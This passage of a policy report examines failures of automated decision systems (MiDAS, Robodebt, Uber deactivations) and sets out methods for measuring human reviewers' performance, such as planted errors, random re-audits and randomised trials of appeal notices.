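The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. It reversed 93 per cent of those in the first batch, which consisted of 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone. The full review, in 2017, covered October 2013 to August 2015.

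| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings (70%) were wrong. This is close to the real error rate because the agency also reviewed people who had never appealed. A reversal cancelled the fraud finding, but some people may still have owed money for an ordinary overpayment.

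Staff probably received different cases from the software, so human involvement may not be the only reason the error rate was halved. If staff had received the same mix, with 85 innocent people in every 100, they would have had to clear at least 73 of the 85 to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44 per cent. Clearing 86 per cent of innocent people would be remarkable for staff who still approved thousands of false accusations. The table is better evidence that a human role did not make the findings safe, since more than two in five were still wrong.

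Lawyers and a trade union exposed the problem and sued in federal court in April 2015. Later that year, the agency stopped making findings by software alone. A 2017 settlement required the agency to review past cases, and by August 2017 it had refunded about $21 million.

Refunds did not cover what people had lost in the meantime, such as homes or good credit. A separate class action for damages began in September 2015, but the state argued that it could not be sued for money over a breach of its constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that argument in July 2022. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in early 2024.

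### Uber: no review, and review in name only

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Deactivated drivers could lose their income overnight. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, for instance when they had taken long detours. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The authority found that nobody at Uber had assessed these cases first, which breached Article 22 of the GDPR, and that the company had not told drivers enough about how its systems worked.

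The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, over information for drivers, and €290 million in 2024, over transfers of their data to the United States.

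Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. However, The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that the company said it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by software alone, which suggests that it once did. The wording may be the journalists' own.

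The figure of 126 covers one year and leaves out everyone blocked on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published a total, so outsiders cannot work out the fine per driver harmed. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

Reuters reported in August that Uber would appeal, and PPC Land reports that it has done so. The company is still contesting its 2023 and 2024 fines, so a final result could take years. Fines go to the state, so to get compensation, drivers will need the class action that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing.

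Drivers in Britain and Portugal took Uber to court in the Netherlands after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the deactivations, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or how they had weighed each case, and the reviewers had never spoken to the drivers. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore applied, so Uber had to explain its decisions. The court also ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about automated decisions, including deductions from their pay.

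The Court of Appeal's approach helps people whose human review may have been only a formality. A driver can't see how a review team works, so a court that required the driver to prove a lack of real consideration would almost always side with the company. By asking Uber for evidence, the court gave employers a reason to record what their reviewers do. But the case took about two and a half years, and the drivers got information from it, not their lost earnings.

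### What individual appeals could not fix

| Case | Human role in the decisions | Who exposed the fault | What people have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Mostly none | Tribunal members, litigants, a Royal Commission | Refunds of what they repaid, A$112 million, and a share of A$475 million to come |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials investigated and decided | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament | More than €1.7 billion in basic compensation by the end of 2025 |
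| MiDAS | None in about two-thirds of the findings | Lawyers and a trade union | About $21 million in refunds by 2017, and a $20 million settlement |
| Uber | None, according to the regulator; disputed for permanent deactivations | Drivers and a human rights organisation | Nothing from the fine |

Only some of these cases are evidence against human reviewers. Robodebt and most of MiDAS had no reviewers, and the Australian department created much of its problem by removing the officers who used to phone employers. Ben Green's argument that human oversight makes bad systems acceptable fits the Dutch case better, since officials there took part in the decisions and the families still lost. The officials' main problem was a rule that turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, and reading the files more carefully would not have changed that rule.

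Individual appeals have the same weakness. An appeal can correct an error in one file, such as Maria Keller's phone bill, but people who appealed Robodebt debts were disputing the rule that produced them. A successful appeal removed one debt while the software kept calculating others the same way.

An organisation that wants to keep its rule also has good reason to concede to the few people who fight hardest, because conceding prevents a ruling that would help everyone else. The Australian department did this when it reduced Masterton's debt to zero, and patients accuse UnitedHealth of doing the same when their claims near the end of the appeal process. Each concession is real redress for the person who receives it, and it makes the redress process appear to work.

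Australia has tried to close this gap. Its new tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can take up a case that matters beyond one person, and other members must consider its decision in similar cases. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he described these changes, thinks they would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible, but the department ignored 431 decisions and might also have found ways around a panel.

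The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) went further, recommending that agencies pause debt recovery while a person disputes the debt, unless a law expressly provides otherwise, and publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Any of these measures would have helped people who never appealed.

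### What groups and outside institutions added

The similar stories of 171 drivers gave regulators a reason to examine the software, whereas one blocked driver in Paris might have been a fraudster or unlucky. González Pérez had the same advantage because many parents from one agency came to her. Group action also spreads the cost. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for years over a debt of A$2,600, but a class action can be worthwhile for hundreds of thousands of such debts.

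Claimants who settle early may get their money sooner, but they may receive too little because they lack evidence. The first Robodebt settlement paid A$112 million when the claimants lacked the key documents. After the Royal Commission obtained those documents, a second settlement added more than four times as much.

No outside institution was reliable in every case. The Dutch and Australian ombudsmen both investigated in 2017. The Dutch ombudsman helped to expose the scandal, but the Royal Commission found that officials had used deception to obtain the Australian ombudsman's report. Courts ended Robodebt, but the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the tax authority's harsh rule for years. The Dutch press kept public attention on the scandal when the courts would not. In Australia, a minister used information about individual benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.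 A country with several independent routes has a better chance that one will work, though each adds cost and delay.

The repair schemes suggest that refunds can be handled separately from compensation for other harm. The Australian agency's records showed whom it had charged and how much they had paid, so it could make refunds without asking people to prove anything. Those records didn't cover distress, lost jobs or broken relationships, which take years to assess whether a Dutch foundation or an Australian law firm does it. An organisation can therefore return wrongly collected money quickly and in bulk, provided it has kept the data, and offer a fixed sum to people who don't want to wait for an individual assessment.

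### Looking for a system whose safeguards worked

This section includes these four cases because both safeguards failed in them. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, and regulators rarely describe a reviewer who quietly corrected 500 mistakes. These records can therefore show how safeguards fail and what it takes to repair the harm, but not how common such failures are. They also can't show that ombudsmen or class actions usually succeed, because a scandal that nobody exposed would not appear among them.

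Amsterdam's Smart Check comes closest to a well-documented success. The city built the model to select welfare applications for investigation, and gave reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* access to the project. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers adjusted it, and in 2023 the city tested it on about 1,600 real applications over about three months. In that trial, it was biased against other groups, including women. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking applications that warranted investigation, and the city cancelled it.

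This is close to the institutional oversight that Green recommends. Amsterdam compared the software with its own staff on live cases, and someone had the authority to end the project when the results were poor. Applicants did not have to discover the bias themselves, and the city did not have to compensate thousands of people later. But this was a small pilot in a rich city that still remembered the Dutch scandal. Because the city cancelled the model, nobody found out whether caseworkers would have kept catching its errors after a few years, or whether a wrongly flagged applicant could have got the decision changed.

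## How oversight and redress could be measured in use

An organisation that uses AI in its decisions needs to know how many of those decisions are wrong, how many of the errors its reviewers catch, and how many correct decisions they wrongly change. It also needs to know how many of the remaining errors it corrects after a complaint. Override rates and appeal statistics don't provide these figures, but the organisation can collect them in other ways.

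### Planting errors in the queue

A bank can measure its reviewers' hit rate by adding refusals it knows to be wrong to their queue and counting how many they overturn. It might copy the file of a customer who repaid an earlier loan, change the name and address, and add somebody else's phone bill. Once the software refuses the altered application, the bank puts it in the queue with that day's real ones.

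Airports have used this method for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US aviation regulator introduced Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records how the screener responds. The idea is older than that. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* quotes a 1964 discussion of the efficiency of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

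The number of planted files depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, 19 times out of 20, the bank needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² cases.

Measuring a hit rate near 60 per cent with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 370 planted errors (3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.0025). If the bank relied on natural errors and 5 per cent of its refusals were wrong, it would have to check about 7,400 files fully to find 370 wrong ones. At twenty minutes a file, that would take almost 2,500 hours. Maria Keller's bank, with 400 refusals a day, could instead add eight files with planted errors each day and finish in just over nine working weeks.

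| Figure to estimate | Expected value | Margin | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, from planted errors | 60% | 5 points | 370 planted files |
| Hit rate, from natural errors | 60% | 5 points | 7,400 fully checked files |
| Share of overrides that are right | 44% | 5 points | 380 checked overrides |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 5% | 1 point | 1,800 fully checked files |

The bank can estimate how often reviewers spoil correct decisions by re-examining a random sample of overrides, which planted errors can't measure. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the break-even rule means that review reduces errors when more than half of the overrides are right. In the earlier example of 100,000 refusals, only 44 per cent were right, and a sample of 380 overrides would be enough to show that the reviewer was doing more harm than good.

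The same method can compare two ways of working. Suppose reviewers see only the score in half the files, and both the score and the evidence behind it in the other half. The bank would need about 350 planted errors in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60 to 70 per cent.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues checked whether the airport method measures what it should. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

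Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items, but they did better on the planted images than in the covert tests, where they found 79 per cent of the items. In earlier research at an international airport, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. A bank should therefore treat its result as a rough upper limit on the real hit rate and rely on it more for comparing procedures or tracking changes.

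Omissions may be especially easy to overlook when designing a test. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. At a bank, the equivalent might be a missing salary payment, which is harder to notice than a debt under the wrong name.

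*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) mixes 45 altered papers with 15 clean ones to count false alarms, which Litvak did not do. Banks could likewise include some refusals that experts have already confirmed were correct.

### Reviewers who know about the test

The airport's screeners knew that planted images were used to measure their performance. Their knowing this doesn't have to distort the results if the planting never stops, because they then always work under observation. If a bank plants errors for nine weeks and then stops, it will learn how its staff work during a test, but not necessarily how they work afterwards.

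Stopping the planted files could also make reviewers worse. People are less likely to notice something they rarely see, and airports plant images partly to counter this. But Buser and colleagues warn that planting can also create a false sense of security, because screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted item. They recommend continuing covert tests, which also cover hand searches. A bank could run covert tests by recruiting test applicants with real phone numbers, since a planted file can't test whether a reviewer rings anyone.

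A manager tempted to rank staff by these scores would first need many results for each person. Buser and colleagues measured the scores' reliability, meaning the share of the variation that reflects real differences between screeners. In the first half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, took 93 images per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend before a score has consequences for an individual, took 159. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, because most screeners were scoring near the top and their scores differed little. If the first half-year's figures applied at Maria's bank, three loan officers sharing eight planted files a day would need about twelve weeks before the bank could fairly judge any of them.

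Planted errors can also help an employer set working hours. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, but nobody has set a comparable limit for loan officers.

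### Keeping the test away from real people

If an error is planted in a real person's file, that person could lose a loan or a week's benefit. The airport system removes the planted item and makes the screener examine the bag again. For loans and benefits, it is safer to use invented applicants or altered copies of closed files, and to block the software from sending letters or reporting to a credit agency. Altered copies still contain personal data, so the bank has to remove whatever identifies the customer. The test also takes reviewers' time away from real applicants, though eight extra files a day adds only 2 per cent to their work.

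In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to log overrides with reasons and to write down the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error for their tests, but lets them choose the figures.

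### Re-examining decisions that nobody appealed

To find out how often the software is wrong, somebody has to reinvestigate a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Planted errors don't show this. The US health department's inspector general reinvestigated a sample of 250 refusals of care once, and American unemployment offices reinvestigate a sample of their decisions every week.

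The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that trained investigators reconstruct a sample of payments and refusals. If a refusal was wrong, they record the cause, who was responsible, and what the claimant, employer and agency had done before the error. States must take part. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a report for a group that campaigns for workers' rights, adds that investigators conduct new interviews as well as read the file. Each year, in each state, they examine at least 150 refusals for each of three reasons: too little past income, the way the claimant lost the job, and other conditions such as looking for work.

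Over ten years, between 9 and 19 per cent of refusals were improper. The causes differed from state to state, and knowing them helps anyone trying to fix them. In 2023, 26 per cent of refusals for low income were improper in California and 35 per cent in Georgia. Almost all of these errors in Georgia came from incorrect wage records. In California, most came from mishandling a rule that lets some claimants qualify on more recent earnings, although the claimant was usually ineligible anyway.

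Many states have that rule, but only 39 per cent of the people it should have covered received a decision under it. Claimants who had never heard of the rule could not have complained that it wasn't applied, so appeals were unlikely to reveal the problem.

The samples are large enough to reveal a serious fault but not a small change. The U.S. Department of Labor's example report for a fictional state puts the rate of improper refusals at about 12 per cent, plus or minus 6 points, based on 128 re-examined refusals. The state couldn't tell from one year's sample whether a drop from 12 to 9 per cent was real.

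The programme also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out wrong refusals that the agency or an appeal had corrected before the investigation. Comparing the two rates shows roughly how many errors redress corrects, but misses later corrections. A bank or benefit office could measure this more fully by following each sampled case until its last chance of appeal had passed. If 12 per cent of refusals were wrong, a sample of 800 refusals would contain about 96 errors, enough to estimate the share corrected to within 10 percentage points.

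Figures like these would also make forecasts more reliable. The simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes that people correct 80 per cent of the real errors that AI flags. Its combined approach is more sensitive to a drop in that figure than to a drop in the share of errors flagged, because flagged cases get no second review. A state could replace the assumed 80 per cent with a measured rate before spending money on the system.

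### Field trials of notices, procedures and help

To find out whether a new notice helps, a bank could send a random half of the people it refuses an e-mail that names the phone bill and explains how to dispute it. The rest would get the usual e-mail about "credit history".

The bank should measure success by counting justified reversals rather than appeals, because a notice that doubled only the hopeless appeals would add work without correcting more errors. In the earlier example, appeals corrected 300 errors for every 100,000 people refused. If the new notice raised the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal from 10 to 15 per cent, appeals would correct 450. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase, the bank would need about 26,000 people in each group. At 400 refusals a day, it could recruit both groups in 130 working days. The results would be easy to check because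 the trial would produce only about 200 justified reversals and a small number of mistaken ones.

A new review procedure is harder to randomise by file, because a reviewer who has learned to check names and addresses can't forget how to do so for the next application. A benefit agency could instead introduce the procedure at two offices a month, in random order. Each month, it could compare the offices that have switched with those that haven't, which would separate the effect of the procedure from changes that affect all offices, such as a recession. With only a dozen offices, though, one unusual manager could distort the result.

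Help with appeals is often scarce, and allocating it by lottery is both fair and a good way to test its effect. In a trial reported in 2012, James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak randomly allocated offers of free representation by Harvard law students to people in Massachusetts with appeals over unemployment benefits. The offer made no statistically significant difference to how often claimants won, and it delayed decisions by about two weeks. This doesn't prove that help is useless, since most claimants won anyway and many of those without an offer found a representative elsewhere. But an adviser who looked only at clients' high success rate would have overestimated the benefit.

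Carroll Seron and colleagues found a large effect in a randomised trial in New York's housing court, published in 2001. Judges ruled against about 22 per cent of tenants with a lawyer and 51 per cent of those without one. The two trials' results may differ because of how much help people could get elsewhere, or how much the procedure depended on legal skill.

Notices have had a clearer effect on benefit claims. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the US tax authority to send different letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice. Simpler letters, and letters that displayed the amount more prominently, led substantially more people to claim. None of these trials tested an appeal against a decision made by software, and claiming a tax credit is easier than disputing a bank's decision. But they show that public bodies can randomise letters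 and legal help without disrupting their work.

When the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argued that lawmakers should require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. It said that if oversight could not prevent a system's biases, the organisation should not use that system in its current form. The Act as adopted does not require such trials.

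### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these designs need somebody to decide which refusals are wrong, which is easy when a phone bill was misplaced but hard when the decision depends on a claimant's back pain. Planted errors work best for facts, such as names, dates and amounts, and catching them is only weak evidence that a reviewer judges harder questions well.

When a decision depends on judgment, an agency could have two experts examine each sampled case without seeing the original decision or each other's answer, and publish how often they disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the cases, the agency probably needs to clarify its rule before it looks for better reviewers. The experts will also make mistakes, and when most of the original decisions are right, even a few mistakes inflate the measured error rate. Suppose 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, and an expert recognises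 90 per cent of those but also marks 4 per cent of the correct refusals as wrong. The measured error rate would be 4.5 + 3.8, or 8.3 per cent.

### Testing compliance with the AI Act

Regulators face a similar choice between quick checks and informative ones. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. At one, an auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. This is quick, but the overseer could still miss every error. The other is to watch people oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

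Such tests require specialists, and their results may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. But Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible, and small firms might avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

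They suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when the checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but it would miss organisations with perfect paperwork and inattentive reviewers. A regulator could also test a random sample of the organisations that pass the checklist. Testing may cost less than it sounds for a bank or benefit office with thousands of similar files, where a few hundred planted errors would be enough. Testing would be much harder for a hospital that uses a system twice a week.

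Most checks available so far are of the first kind. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) matched the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. They distinguish controls, which check processes and safeguards, from tests of how a system behaves. All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. For technical robustness, five of the seven checks are tests.

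European standards could change this, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, were still developing these standards when Buscemi and colleagues wrote in 2025. Langer and colleagues also mention an international draft standard, ISO/IEC 42105. Since the oversight duties for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, the standards bodies may still have time to include a performance test.

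Gaube and colleagues think researchers should next study what overseers must be able to monitor and change, when it is reasonable to give people this responsibility, and how to maintain their expertise over time. Tests with planted errors could help answer all three questions, particularly if an employer repeated the tests for several years. Gaube and colleagues also ask how to evaluate oversight and what to do where meaningful oversight is impossible. Measurement can identify these cases, but somebody still has to decide whether to restrict the software or stop using it.

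### Getting organisations to publish

A bank that publishes a hit rate of 60 per cent admits that its reviewers miss two in five errors, so it may look worse than a competitor that measures nothing. Few organisations are likely to publish such figures unless they all have to.

Even compulsory figures can be of little use. American health insurers now have to publish their refusal and reversal rates, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Public prior authorization data short on insight* reports that the figures can be hard to find and combine all services. Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* adds that insurers have to publish only percentages, not the number of requests or refusals. Without those numbers, averaging insurers' rates can mislead. If one insurer reverses 5 of 10 appealed refusals and another reverses 900 of 1,000, their average rate is 70 per cent,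 although about 90 per cent of all the appeals succeeded.

Privacy rules can also hide results. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* counts at least 5,881 appeals to outside reviewers but gives no total for those that succeeded, because the published data leave out small numbers to protect privacy. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the full figures and publishing totals for larger groups.

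### The 2027 joint action on recruitment

European regulators will soon have a chance to collect comparable evidence from many employers. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. The action will cover tools that screen candidates, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access to information. National authorities can choose whether to take part. EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) explains that such an action ends with a combined report, which authorities can follow up nationally and across the EU.

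An ICO inquiry suggests that a regulator who simply asked employers whether they make solely automated decisions would miss many cases. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many of those with automated recruitment were probably making such decisions without realising it, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. These employers would presumably answer "no". It would be better to ask how many rejected candidates had an application that no person ever opened.

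ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example of acceptable practice in which a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, can also consult CVs, and makes the final decision. A recruiter could do all this and still reject the same people as the software. The European authorities could test for that by asking each employer to have independent recruiters reassess 200 randomly chosen rejected candidates without seeing the software's scores.
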